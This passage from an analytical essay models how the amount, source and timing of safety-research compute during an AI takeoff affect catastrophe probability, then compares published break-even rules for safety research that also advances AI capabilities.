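| Capability research, full redeployment | 0.041 | 2.11% | 0.019 |
| Capability research, no redeployment | 0.041 | 1.18% | 0.035 |

Customers and capability research are equally good sources of safety compute if customers end up with 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff period, which is equivalent to the 34 percent jump in services. Customers end up with 95 percent under full redeployment, which is above this threshold, and 45 percent under no redeployment, which is below it. With no redeployment, the best constant plan cuts capability research to 40.7 percent of compute and gives safety research 14.3 percent. This delays completion by 1.17 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 54.83 percent, almost three percentage points lower than if all the safety compute came from customers.

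At this budget, when safety compute is spent matters more than where it comes from. If it is taken from customer use, spending it early instead of evenly lowers the probability of catastrophe by 6.67 points. Once the planner spends early, also letting it cut capability research lowers the probability by at most another 0.91 points.

The 63.5 percent threshold depends heavily on how fast extra compute loses its value to customers. With a fourth root in place of Gan's square root, losing a point of compute hurts customers more, and the threshold rises to about 240 percent. No customer share can reach that, so capability research should always contribute compute. With a power of three quarters, the threshold is 43 percent, and the compute should come from customers in both redeployment cases. Gan notes that short-run estimates of demand for language models imply that value diminishes very rapidly,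 which favours cutting capability research, though demand may respond more strongly over a longer period.

The threshold also depends on the size of the budget and on how much safety learning needs dedicated compute. Above a budget of about 30 percent of takeoff-period services, customers have so little compute left that it is better to take compute from capability research, even under full redeployment. The same is true if nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because researchers then learn little from extra chips but still have more time to learn if the pace is slower.

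### When safety learning grows with the compute stock

In the baseline, capability research speeds up as the compute stock grows, but the rate of safety learning depends only on safety research's share of compute. A 5 percent share therefore produces knowledge no faster in month 18 than at the start, although it contains eight times as much compute. This is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's remark that some safety research needs large amounts of compute.

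Gan therefore tests a variant in which the half of learning that uses compute also grows with the square root of the stock, K:

dS/dt = σ [1/2 + (1/2)(s/s₀)^(1/2) (K/K₀)^(1/2)],

where K₀ is the stock at the start. By month 18, learning at the usual share is 1.9 times as fast as it was at first. The total knowledge at the end is 2.14 instead of 1.55, and the full-speed probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 59.22 percent with no change in the shares. Extra safety compute also achieves more. A constant safety share of 14.5 percent, with customers paying, leaves a probability of about 35 percent in the variant and 58 percent in the baseline.

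Gan chose the baseline values of σ and the unprotected hazards so that full speed would give a 75 percent chance of catastrophe without this extra learning. The 59.22 percent comes from adding the learning while keeping those values fixed, so it is not a more optimistic estimate of the danger from AI. Anyone who believes both the 75 percent and the faster learning would have to assume that unprotected AI is more dangerous than in the baseline, or that σ is lower.

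The variant also weakens the case for using safety compute early. In the baseline, as the stock grows each month, each point of share becomes more valuable to customers but not to safety research, so the planner does well to use safety compute before customers have to give up more value for it. When safety learning also grows with the stock, this advantage of acting early disappears. The planner still has reason to start early, because early knowledge protects against more of the remaining hazard and because customers get more out of their compute as the models improve.

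## How much the spillover raises catastrophe probability at a fixed allocation

If safety research also advances capability, extra safety compute makes dangerous systems arrive sooner and leaves researchers less time to learn before each one. Three of the thirteen versions of the safety technology that Gan considers include this effect. For the allocations examined so far, it usually adds about one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe, while the safety compute itself lowers it by about twenty.

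### The spillover term

Without spillover, the research share x affects the pace of progress through the factor (x/x₀)^ε, which Gan calls the research multiplier. It is 1 at the full-speed share, x₀. To add the spillover, Gan replaces it with

((x + χs)/(x₀ + χs₀))^ε, with χ = 0.2.

The spillover coefficient, χ, converts safety compute into an equivalent amount of capability compute. When χ is 0.2, five chips doing safety research advance capability as much as one chip doing capability research. Gan gives no source for this value.

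With a spillover coefficient of 0.2, five extra points of safety compute make progress about 1 percent faster, not a fifth faster. At full speed, capability research contributes 50 points of compute and safety research contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1, for an effective total of 51. The extra five points raise the total to 52, an increase of about 2 percent. Because ε is 1/2, the pace rises by about half that.

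The denominator makes the fraction equal 1 at the full-speed shares, whatever χ is, so takeoff on the full-speed path still takes 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is still 75 percent. Without the denominator, the existing 5 percent of safety compute would bring completion forward to month 17.9 even if the planner changed nothing. Gan's choice makes sense because the 18 months is a forecast about developers who already do some safety research, so it should already include any spillover from that research. But this means the model includes only the spillover from extra safety compute, and can't show how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive because of the safety research that developers do now.

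A little algebra shows when the spillover matters. Call x̃ the research share that would produce the same pace if there were no spillover:

x̃ = x₀(x + χs)/(x₀ + χs₀).

The difference between x̃ and the actual research share is

x̃ − x = χ(x₀s − xs₀)/(x₀ + χs₀).

The spillover does not raise catastrophe probability when safety research gets one chip for every ten that capability research gets, as it does at full speed. The spillover speeds up progress only if the planner raises that ratio.

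### Who gives up the compute

Moving one unit of compute from customers to safety research raises effective capability compute, x + χs, by χ. Moving it from capability research instead lowers effective capability compute by 1 − χ, because spillover replaces only a fraction χ of the unit removed. With χ at 0.2, taking the unit from customers speeds capability up slightly, while taking it from capability research still slows capability down, by about four fifths as much as it would without spillover.

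Suppose the planner raises the safety share from 5 to 10 percent. If customers pay, effective compute rises from 51 points to 52, and the research multiplier is √(52/51), or about 1.010. By the research-clock formula, completion comes at the month t for which

1.010 × (2^(t/12) − 1) ≈ 1.83,

which gives t ≈ 17.9. Capability arrives about three days early. If capability research pays, effective compute falls to 45 + 2 = 47 points, the multiplier is √(47/51), or about 0.960, and completion comes at month 18.46. Without spillover the same cut would have put completion at month 18.60, so the spillover cancels a little under a quarter of the delay.

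Gan does not report probabilities for a 10 percent safety share, but the model's equations give them.

| Who pays for the rise from 5% to 10% | Completion, no spillover | Completion, χ = 0.2 | Probability, no spillover | Probability, χ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | month 18.00 | month 17.89 | 65.05% | 65.35% |
| Capability research | month 18.60 | month 18.46 | 63.41% | 63.79% |

In both rows, the extra safety compute lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent by about ten points or more, and the spillover raises it by less than half a point. The spillover's effect is roughly the same in both rows, even though the first developer finishes early and the second finishes late. The effect depends on how much sooner each level of capability arrives than it would have without the spillover, which is a few days in both cases.

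### The cost at larger safety shares

Gan's main comparisons use larger increases in safety research. If freed compute can go to customers after takeoff (full redeployment), the rule Gan tests gives 50 percent of compute to capability research and 14.5 percent to safety. If it can't (no redeployment), the rule gives them 41 and 14 percent. Gan searches over shares in steps of half a percentage point, so the safety share under full redeployment is 14.5 percent rather than the 14.77 percent that exhausts the service budget. Gan evaluates each rule with and without spillover, then repeats this for the variant in which safety learning grows with the compute stock.

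| Safety learning | Redeployment | No spillover | χ = 0.2 | Rise in probability | Rise in cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Full | 58.05% | 58.68% | 0.63 points | 0.015 |
| Baseline | None | 55.32% | 56.13% | 0.81 points | 0.018 |
| Grows with compute stock | Full | 35.23% | 36.18% | 0.95 points | 0.015 |
| Grows with compute stock | None | 30.97% | 32.13% | 1.16 points | 0.017 |

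The last column, calculated from Gan's probabilities, is nearly constant. The spillover seems to raise the probability of catastrophe more when safety learning grows with the compute stock, but most of that difference comes from converting hazard to probability. A small rise in cumulative hazard raises the probability of catastrophe by that rise times the chance of survival. That chance is about 42 percent in the first row and about 65 percent in the third, so the same extra hazard adds more percentage points in the third row.

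The first row can be reproduced by hand. With 50 percent of compute in capability research and 14.5 percent in safety,

x̃ = 0.50 × 0.529/0.51 ≈ 0.519,

so the developer progresses as if capability research had 1.9 extra points of compute. Near this allocation, cumulative hazard rises at the rate H_x = 0.819 per unit of research share. The product is 0.0186 × 0.819, or about 0.015, which matches the table. Multiplying by the 42 percent chance of survival gives about 0.6 percentage points.

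The spillover is harmful here almost entirely because the developer finishes about six days early, at month 17.8, which leaves safety researchers less time to learn. In the breakdown of H_x, the resulting loss in knowledge adds about 0.019 to cumulative hazard, while shorter exposure to state risk removes about 0.003.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the spillover has a smaller effect. All the hazards shrink in the same proportion, so the same rule gives a probability of about 16.5 percent, and the spillover raises it by about a quarter of a percentage point.

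#### A higher cost when safety compute comes early

These figures are for constant shares. The best customer-funded plan that changes the shares once, with most of its safety research in the first year, has a catastrophe probability of 52.14 percent without spillover. Gan doesn't report this plan's probability with spillover, but the same equations give about 53.7 percent. That increase of roughly 1.6 points is more than twice the increase with constant shares.

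The difference has two causes. First, the plan changes shares at a set level of capability, and the spillover brings that level forward by about ten days, so the period of intensive safety research ends sooner. A planner could avoid this effect by changing shares on a set date instead. Second, the spillover speeds up progress during the first year, when AI is least dangerous, and every later level then arrives about a week early. The developer goes through the dangerous levels slightly more slowly, because it reaches them when the compute stock is smaller. An early pause has the opposite effect.

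Early safety spending is still clearly better than constant spending at this value of χ, with a catastrophe probability of 53.7 percent compared with 58.7. But Gan's formal result about when the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall assumes no spillover, so it doesn't settle whether early spending remains better at larger values of χ.

### When the spillover outweighs the protection

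Extra safety compute has a direct benefit, because it speeds up safety learning, and an indirect effect through the pace of capability. Gan's H_s measures the first and H_x the second. With spillover, one more unit of safety compute raises the equivalent research share, x̃, by

χ' = χx₀/(x₀ + χs₀)

if customers pay. The total effect on cumulative hazard is then H_s + χ'H_x, where H_x is evaluated at the faster pace. H_s is negative, so the extra compute remains beneficial as long as

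−H_s > χ'H_x.

For χ = 0.2, χ' is 0.196. With 14.77 percent allocated to safety research, the direct gain is 3.285 and the spillover loss is about 0.196 × 0.819, or 0.16. The spillover therefore cancels about 5 percent of the direct gain from the last unit of safety compute.

If capability research pays, the planner also removes a unit from x, and the condition becomes

−H_s + (1 − χ)H_x × x₀/(x₀ + χs₀) > 0.

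When faster progress raises the risk and χ is below 1, both terms are positive and the transfer always helps. At the same allocation, the gain falls by about 4 percent, from 4.104 to about 3.93. In terms of hazard, capability research therefore remains about 25 percent better than customers as a source of safety compute.

The direct gain shrinks as safety research grows, because the part of learning that depends on compute has diminishing returns. The spillover doesn't diminish in the same way, since each unit of safety compute adds the same amount to x + χs. At the full-speed shares, −H_s is about 10.1 times H_x, but at a safety share of 14.77 percent it is only about 4.0 times H_x. The spillover therefore matters more to a planner at the fifteenth percentage point of safety compute than at the sixth.

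The figure of 4.0 is not the value of χ at which more safety compute starts to do harm. The denominator makes χ' smaller than χ, so χ' reaches 4.0 only when χ is about 6.7. At that value, the developer would also be moving so much faster than at full speed that H_x would be well below 0.819, because research has diminishing returns and less time remains to lose.

The denominator also limits the harm. However large χ becomes, χ' can't exceed x₀/s₀, which is 10. At the full-speed shares the direct gain is 10.1 times H_x, so the first extra unit of customer-funded safety compute reduces hazard for every value of χ. Even if safety compute drives all capability progress, raising the safety share to 14.77 percent still lowers the probability of catastrophe, but only from 75 to about 74 percent.

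A margin of 10.1 against 10 is much too small to support a general claim that safety compute always helps. The margin depends on the fitted value of σ and on the ten-to-one ratio between the two kinds of research at full speed. The ceiling also comes from holding the full-speed path fixed. If χ is very large, holding that path fixed amounts to assuming that existing safety research already produces most of the progress in the 18-month forecast.

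A more useful test is χ = 1, where a chip in safety research advances capability as much as a chip in capability research. With 50 percent of compute in capability research and 14.5 percent in safety, the probability of catastrophe is then about 61 percent, compared with 58 percent without spillover. So even a spillover five times as strong as Gan's cancels less than a fifth of the 17-point reduction. If the compute for safety comes from capability research instead, the planner gets extra protection without slowing progress. A developer that believed χ = 1 would have no reason to do dedicated capability research, so the value seems extreme for safety research as a whole, though not necessarily for every project.

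### Where the spillover lowers the risk

The spillover raises the probability of catastrophe only if H_x is positive, meaning that faster progress is dangerous. When safety productivity is below 16.3 percent of its baseline, H_x is negative, so a spillover that shortens the takeoff period reduces cumulative hazard.

At a tenth of baseline productivity, H_x is −0.345, so the same 1.9 extra points of research share lower cumulative hazard by about 0.006. This hardly matters because the probability of catastrophe is about 99 percent when safety research is so unproductive, and the spillover lowers it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In Gan's less dangerous world, where full speed at baseline productivity carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the probability at this lower productivity is about 61 percent, and the spillover lowers it by about a twentieth of a percentage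 point.

The change of sign matters more if the compute comes from capability research. Moving compute from there to safety research that doesn't improve safety increases hazard by prolonging exposure to state risk. With a spillover of χ = 0.2, the safety research still produces some capability progress, so the extra exposure is about a fifth smaller.

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to avoid general capability gains as a precaution, and Gan's figures give that advice some support. Under the constant rule, the spillover raises catastrophe probability by about 0.6 points when faster progress is dangerous, and could lower it by only a small fraction of that when it isn't. If step risk rose with the pace of progress, the increase would be larger and the spillover would help over a narrower range.

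### How safety compute may differ from Gan's term

#### One coefficient for every project

Gan's term uses the same χ for all safety research, at every share and every stage of the takeoff period. The contrast between preference training and calibration suggests that χ differs between real projects.

Differences between projects don't matter if their mix stays the same. If half of the extra compute went to projects with a coefficient of 0.4 and half to projects with a coefficient of zero, capability would advance as much as if every project had a coefficient of 0.2. But the mix probably does change when safety research grows from 5 percent of compute to 15. A developer choosing for itself would presumably start with the projects that also improve its products. Later projects would then have lower coefficients, and Gan would overstate the spillover's effect. Gan could instead understate it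 if a developer relabels some of its capability research as safety research to meet a quota. The effect depends on the coefficient for the extra compute, which could be far from the average.

The coefficient could also change as AI improves. Most of the hazard comes late in the takeoff period, but a spillover in the first year still makes the most dangerous capability levels arrive sooner. A planner therefore has to account for early spillovers even though early models are fairly safe.

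#### An immediate effect

In Gan's spillover term, a chip speeds up capability as soon as it starts doing safety research. In practice, someone has to finish the research, notice that it also helps capability, and build it into the next model. This delay helps the planner, because a technique that arrives after the takeoff period can't shorten it.

If the spillover from extra safety compute takes six months to appear, completion under the constant rule with 14.5 percent in safety research comes at month 17.84 instead of month 17.80. This lag removes only about 23 percent of the speed-up, because compute is still scarce in the first six months and the developer does less than a quarter of its total research effort in that time. A 12-month lag would remove about 55 percent.

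#### Compute that simply adds up

In the sum x + χs, the two kinds of compute are substitutes, so if the planner takes chips away from capability research, enough extra chips in safety research can make up for them. This assumption is reasonable for small changes but produces strange results for large ones.

Gan's companion paper includes a rule it calls a pause with safety. The developer stops dedicated capability research and moves all of that compute into safety, which then has 55 percent of the stock. The companion paper has no spillover, so capability stands still under this rule. With the additive term and χ at 0.2, effective capability compute is 0.2 × 55, or 11 points, down from 51, and capability advances at √(11/51), or 46 percent of the normal pace. After a year of the pause, the developer would have made as much progress as it makes in 6.6 months at full speed. If the pause continued,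 the developer would finish the whole takeoff period at month 27.6, within the 12-month deadline.

That is hard to believe if safety research mostly produces improvements that capability researchers then have to use. Suppose instead that safety compute makes capability research more productive, so that the pace of progress is proportional to x^ε s^η. Setting η to about 0.01 gives the first extra unit of safety compute the same effect as in Gan's version. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.5 percent then speeds up progress by about 1.0 percent, compared with 1.8 percent under the additive term, and pausing capability research stops capability progress even if safety research continues. The multiplicative form also implies, oddly, that a developer with no safety compute would make no progress. But for the moderate increases that Gan studies, it suggests that 0.6 points is more likely too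 high than too low, given the same initial effect.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) also uses a multiplicative link, but in the other direction. Developers divide their resources between safety and performance, and a system's safety depends on both the resources put into safety and how capable the system is. The parameter θ is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by one percent. If θ is positive, a more capable system needs more safety effort to be equally safe, which the paper calls a safety tax. For instance, a car that can drive itself on city streets needs more safety work than one that does so only on motorways.

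Gan's model has a similar effect, because hazard rises with capability. This effect and the spillover reinforce each other, since safety compute advances capability and greater capability means safety requires more compute. The model captures this only through earlier arrival dates, because the spillover doesn't change how dangerous each capability level is once the developer reaches it.

### If safety knowledge advances capability

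Capability researchers can use a safety team's findings long after the team has finished using the compute that produced them. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, discusses Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3), a language-model design published in December 2022 that was inspired by earlier interpretability work and can handle longer texts than the standard design. Whatever H3 turned out to be worth, the spillover came through a published idea that other people picked up later, so its size had little to do with how much compute safety researchers were using at the time.

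Growth economists have a standard way to represent this. In the ideas production function, which Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager use as a point of comparison for their own model, the growth of knowledge depends on the resources in research and on the knowledge that already exists. The same approach suggests a variant of Gan's pace equation in which safety knowledge, S, takes the place of safety compute:

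dF/dt = φ(F) (xK)^ε e^(λ[S − S₀(F)]).

Here S₀(F) is the safety knowledge the developer would have at capability F under full speed. Like Gan's denominator, it leaves the full-speed path unchanged. The new parameter, λ, sets how strongly extra safety knowledge speeds up capability research. Nobody has estimated λ, so we assume for illustration that each extra halving of the hazard makes capability research 5 percent faster, which gives λ ≈ 0.07.

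Under the constant rule with 14.5 percent in safety research, Gan's term makes progress 1.8 percent faster throughout. In the variant, progress is no faster at first, because the developer has no extra knowledge yet, but it is nearly 4 percent faster by the end. Development finishes at about the same time in both, but the developer in the variant gains most of its speed late, when AI is most dangerous. This late speedup shortens exposure to state risk when that risk is highest, but if step risk rises with the pace, it also makes the final steps riskier.

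The variant differs more from Gan's version when safety spending comes early. Under Gan's term, the spillover stops as soon as the safety share returns to 5 percent. In the variant, it continues because the safety knowledge remains. The plan that spends heavily on safety for a year leaves the developer with about 0.66 more safety knowledge, so its capability research would be nearly 5 percent faster for the rest of the takeoff period. A pause with safety would hold capability constant while it lasted, but development would then resume faster than before because of both the added safety knowledge and the accumulated compute.

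A planner would also find it harder to reverse this kind of spillover. In Gan's version, cutting the safety share stops the side effect at once, but a finding remains known after the cut. The planner can then only control who learns of it, and unpublished safety research protects fewer developers.

The variant's weakness is that S measures knowledge by the hazard it removes, and the findings that remove the most hazard may not be the ones that help capability research most. A method for detecting deception might remove a lot of hazard but be little help in building stronger models, while a finding about how models process long texts might help capability research a lot and remove little hazard. A better model would track the two kinds of knowledge separately, but it would need at least one more parameter that nobody has measured.

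## Break-even rules: how much capability progress safety work may bring with it

A researcher choosing between two projects can't run Gan's model on each, so people in AI safety have proposed simpler rules that weigh a project's contribution to safety against its contribution to capability. These rules differ widely in how much capability progress they allow. A project that is 96 percent capability research would pass one of them, while a project that yields twenty units of safety for every unit of capability would fail another, given pessimistic inputs.

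### Three guesses multiplied together

The forum post *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, from 2023, argues that safety researchers should advance capabilities only if the case for doing so is overwhelming. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose views the post criticises, replied that the question needs numbers. He suggested three:

- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety (preventing catastrophes that threaten humanity) as a share of all AI researchers. He guessed 1 or 10 percent, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
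- B is how much these researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore the side effect, relative to what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10 percent.
- C is the harm from speeding up capabilities by a month, divided by the good from speeding up safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

Suppose all the safety researchers work for a month. They produce a month of safety progress and bring capabilities forward by about A × B months. Each month of capability progress does C times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, so the side effect, as a fraction of the benefit, is

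A × B × C = 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.1.

If A is 1 percent, the product is 0.01. The side effect therefore cancels between 1 and 10 percent of the value of safety research. This range includes the roughly 5 percent that Gan calculates for the last unit of safety compute.

C is above 1 because faster capabilities progress takes a month away from every kind of preparation, not only safety research. If ten kinds matter about equally, C is about 10. Christiano thought 10 was cautious for 2023 and expected C to rise as the wider world began adapting to AI. If C reached 100, with A and B both at 10 percent, the side effect would cancel the whole benefit.

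His other corrections make the side effect smaller. Better hardware, experience with products and a growing workforce also bring powerful AI closer, and he attributes less than 30 percent of the total to capability research. He estimates that the side effect cancels about 1 percent of the value of safety progress. Avoiding it could easily lose more. He guesses that giving up 30 percent of possible safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as scaling down all safety work by 30 percent, partly because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

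The main disagreement is about B. Christiano's impression was that many people in AI safety put it near 100 percent, or even 1,000 percent for good alignment work. Those values would raise the side effect from his estimate of 1 percent of the benefit to about 10 percent and 100 percent, respectively. B can exceed 100 percent only if safety researchers advance capabilities more by accident than they would on purpose. Some people believe safety researchers have unusually valuable ideas for new AI designs. Christiano answered that such ideas have mattered much less than spending more money on larger models, and that the field keeps overrating them.

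The value of C also depends on whether many people can work on alignment in parallel, which is disputed. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that alignment needs long stretches of work by a few people, as general relativity did, whereas many people can advance capabilities in parallel. If he is right, adding researchers later won't make up for lost months, and C should be higher. Christiano disagrees with him.

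### Ranking projects by their ratio

Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to improve the balance of safety to capabilities could be read as a reason to choose the project with the highest ratio of safety progress to capability progress.

A ratio is at least better than a yes-or-no label. People had argued over whether training on human preferences was safety work or capability work. Another forum post, *dual useness is a ratio*, treats it as both and criticises the proportions, because the training helps a lot with the alignment a company needs to sell a product but much less with the alignment that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

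As a way to rank projects, though, the ratio fails in a simple case that Christiano raised. Suppose one project produces 1 unit of safety and no capability, and another produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. The ratio rule picks the first, since its ratio is infinite. Christiano would instead score a project by

safety progress − X × capability progress,

where X is the harm from a unit of capability relative to the good from a unit of safety. The projects score 1 and 10 − X, so the larger one is better whenever X is below 9.

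The ratio rule would be right if researchers could repeat the small project ten times for the same effort, because they would then get 10 units of safety with no side effect. It would also make sense if only a fixed amount of capability progress were tolerable and researchers were plentiful, because the aim would then be to get the most safety from each unit of progress. But good safety projects are hard to copy and researchers are scarce, so Christiano's objection seems right.

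A ratio can still show whether a project is worth doing at all. Christiano's score is positive when the project's ratio of safety to capability exceeds X, but X is hard to choose.

### Where the 97 percent threshold comes from

Ryan Carey, in a short forum post, proposed a threshold that doesn't require anyone to know X. Add up everyone's contributions to safety, s, and to capability, c, and assume that AI turns out well if s > c/k for some constant k. Since nobody knows k, Carey treats any increase in s/c as an improvement in the odds. A project that contributes sᵢ to safety and cᵢ to capability raises the ratio if

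(s + sᵢ)/(c + cᵢ) > s/c,

which simplifies to sᵢ/cᵢ > s/c. The project only has to beat the world's average.

Carey supposes that the AI world puts 3 percent of its effort into safety. A project then helps as long as capability makes up less than 97 percent of its contribution. For example, if there are 3 units of safety work and 97 of capability work, adding one unit that is half of each raises the ratio of safety to capability from 3/97, or 0.031, to 3.5/97.5, or 0.036. Carey concludes that a typical safety researcher should worry a bit less about helping capabilities and a bit more about contributing enough to safety.

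The 97 percent comes entirely from the assumption about current effort, not from any estimate of how much safety research the world needs. Ozzie Gooen objected that if the average contributor does a lot of harm, someone who does slightly less is still doing harm. Carey's own condition supports the objection. A project changes the safety margin, s − c/k, by sᵢ − cᵢ/k, so it widens the margin only if sᵢ/cᵢ > 1/k. That threshold is the ratio of safety to capabilities research that the world needs, which may be far above the current ratio.

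Gooen and Shovelain had used the needed ratio in 2015, in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*. They assume that a fixed amount of research remains before somebody can build general AI, and another fixed amount before somebody can build it safely. In one example, 200 units of capability research and 2,000 units of safety research remain, so a project must produce at least ten units of safety per unit of capability. This is more than 300 times as strict as Carey's 0.031. A mathematics paper that produces 0.09 units of capability per unit of safety passes, while a simulation of a rat that produces 0.17 fails. If only 20 units of capability research remained, even a project with a ratio of 20 to 1 would make things worse.

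Their model assumes that whichever threshold the world reaches first determines the outcome, a weakness Gooen acknowledged in the discussion. If developers have a long time to correct a general AI after building it, reaching the capability threshold first is much less serious.

A reply to Carey proposed a correction that partly moves towards the stricter rule. It would compare a project with the world's total contributions over time, giving more weight to possible futures in which the researcher's work matters more. That work matters most when the world narrowly succeeds or fails. In those futures the final s/c is close to 1/k, so beating the world's average and meeting the world's need are nearly the same test.

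The correction could lower the threshold a lot. Suppose that in the futures that matter most, governments and companies eventually take the danger seriously, and safety ends up with 40 percent of all contributions. A project would then have to be less than 60 percent capability to pass. A half-and-half project would still pass, but one that is 70 percent capability would fail, although it passes easily when the threshold is 97 percent.

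### A safety fund that leaks into capabilities

These rules judge one project at a time. A fund faces the further question of whether it can make up for leakage by spending more. Gooen and Shovelain consider a group trying to finish the safety research before everyone else finishes the capability research. If the needed ratio is 10 and each unit of the group's safety research leaks l units of capability, the group must produce

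10/(1 − 10l)

units of safety research for each unit of capability research done elsewhere. That is 10 units with no leakage and 20 units if l is 0.05. At l = 0.1, no amount is enough.

In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) finds a similar limit in a model of competing developers. A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm they impose on others. In the model, a regulator helps AI companies share compute and data, charges them for the acceleration this causes, and spends the money on alignment research.

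Some of that research also advances capabilities. Kapelko represents this with ρ, the correlation between the funded work and general capability across many models and benchmarks. If f is the funding per year, then

dλ/dt = α(1 − ρ)f and μ = μ₀ + κρf.

Here λ is the rate of safety learning. A developer that does τ years of safety research before release has a probability of 1 − e^(−λτ) of releasing its AI safely. The variable μ represents capability progress and is the growth rate of the value of a developer's AI project. The constant α converts money into safety learning, and κ converts money into faster growth.

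The outcome of the race depends on two gaps. The capability gap, Γ, is the logarithm of the factor by which the leading project's value must grow before competition pushes the developer to release it. The safety gap, L\*, is the value of λτ at which competition stops leading developers to release AI whose expected harm outweighs the gain. For instance, an L\* of 3 means the probability of a safe release must reach about 95 percent.

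If safety learning starts from zero, the fund closes the safety gap after L\*/[τα(1 − ρ)f] years. The leading developer closes the capability gap after Γ/(μ₀ + κρf) years. The fund wins if it finishes first, which requires

f[τΓα(1 − ρ) − L\*κρ] > L\*μ₀.

The right side is positive, so the expression in square brackets must be positive too. That gives the critical value

ρ_crit = τΓα/(τΓα + L\*κ).

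When ρ is at or above ρ_crit, no amount of funding can close the safety gap before the capability gap closes. A larger capability gap raises ρ_crit because it leaves more time for safety work. A larger safety gap lowers ρ_crit because it requires more safety work, and leakage from that work shortens the time available.

#### A numerical example

Kapelko doesn't estimate these quantities, so the values here are invented. Let τ = 2 years, Γ = 1.5, L\* = 3, α = 0.5, κ = 0.25 and μ₀ = 0.3 a year, with funding in billions of dollars a year. Then τΓα = 1.5 and L\*κ = 0.75, so

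ρ_crit = 1.5/(1.5 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67.

The table gives the funding at which the fund and the leading developer would finish at the same time. The fund needs slightly more than this to win.

| ρ | Break-even funding per year | Time until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.60 billion | 5.0 years |
| 0.2 | $0.86 billion | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | $2.40 billion | 2.5 years |
| 0.6 | $6.00 billion | 1.25 years |
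| 0.67 or more | no amount | – |

Raising leakage from zero to ρ = 0.6 multiplies the necessary funding by ten, because the fund must also offset the capability acceleration it causes. Doubling the capability gap to 3 would raise ρ_crit to 0.8, and doubling the safety gap to 6 would lower it to 0.5.

#### When more funding does harm

The theorem shows that above ρ_crit, no amount of funding can make the rate of safety learning that developers reach before release high enough. It doesn't show that a well-funded regulator is then strictly worse than inaction, as Kapelko claims. In the formula behind ρ_crit, extra funding still raises that rate unless ρ is 1.

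That formula is also too generous to the fund. It credits developers with two years of research at the final, fastest rate of learning, even when they have only 1.25 years, as at ρ = 0.6. Kapelko also gives a stricter version that adds up learning as it happens. Starting from zero, total learning by the time of release is then

½α(1 − ρ)f × [Γ/(μ₀ + κρf)]².

This rises with funding until κρf = μ₀, when leakage has doubled the pace of capability progress, and then falls. So for any ρ above zero, further funding does harm beyond that point. In the example with ρ = 0.5, the turning point is $2.4 billion a year. Total learning is then about 1.9, well short of the 3 that the fund needs. The highest ρ at which the fund can succeed falls from 0.67 to about 0.38.

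There is also a value of ρ above which even the first dollar does harm, provided that developers are already learning about safety without the fund. If they learn at a constant rate λ₀, the stricter version puts this value at

αΓ/(αΓ + 2λ₀κ).

With λ₀ = 0.5 a year, it is 0.75. A fund with ρ between 0.38 and 0.75 can therefore be useful in small amounts, even if it could not have won the race starting from zero.

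All these thresholds assume that a correlation equals the share of the budget that leaks into capabilities. This is a strong assumption, because safety and capability benchmark scores can rise together even if the funded research did not cause the capability gains.

### When the required safety investment changes

Carey's k stays fixed as AI improves, as does Gooen and Shovelain's required ratio. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) lets the requirement change. The safety tax is the total investment in safety that a technology needs, divided by the total investment in its capabilities. At a 10 percent tax, society needs to spend ten cents on safety for every dollar it spends on capabilities.

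The tax changes differently depending on the problem. Fire-resistant materials work for buildings much larger than their inventors had in mind, so the required safety investment levels off once somebody finds the solution. Computer security needs continuing investment because new systems bring new vulnerabilities. Most technologies probably combine the two patterns. Weak systems need little protection and mature ones need only routine precautions, but systems in between also require spending on the research that discovers those precautions. Cotton-Barratt therefore expects the tax to peak in the middle and then settle at a lower level. For AI, he thinks the peak probably comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

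This changes the break-even rule. The average tax shows how much safety work a given level of capability needs in total, but a project's side effect moves the world to a slightly higher level. The relevant quantity is how much extra safety that step requires. If S(C) is the safety investment needed at capability C, a project that adds s to safety and c to capability breaks even when

s = S′(C) × c,

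where S′(C) is the slope of the curve.

Suppose that reaching capability 100 needs 20 units of safety investment, and reaching 110 needs 50. The average tax is 20 percent at the lower level and about 45 percent at the higher one, but each extra unit of capability between them requires 3 more units of safety. A project that adds 2 units of safety and one unit of capability therefore leaves the world one unit of safety further behind, even though its ratio is far above both averages. Once the curve of required safety levels off, the same capability gain would require almost no additional safety. The forum post *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* makes the general point that whether research does net good depends on the research around it.

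The required investment also depends on how much risk people will accept. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk, and thinks the curves for AI may be far apart because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. A project that breaks even for someone who accepts a 10 percent risk could therefore fail to do so for someone who accepts only 1 percent. The safety tax may also vary by task. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* suggests that developers might confine the most burdensome precautions to the riskiest uses of AI, which would make a high tax easier to bear.

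### Time, scale and counterfactual progress

The rules give different answers partly because they make different assumptions about when progress happens, how effects grow with the amount of work, and what others would have discovered anyway.

| Rule | Time | Scale | Progress by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's product | Every month of acceleration does the same harm | Effects grow in proportion to the number of researchers | Must already be reflected in B |
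| Highest ratio | Plays no part | Plays no part | Plays no part unless gains are net of what others would do |
| Carey's threshold | Only totals matter | The project is small compared with the world | Others don't change their work in response |
| Gooen and Shovelain | Only the order of two thresholds matters | Every unit of research counts equally | Outside research continues at a constant rate |
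| Kapelko | Safety learning must finish before release | Each dollar buys the same amount | All leaked progress is additional |
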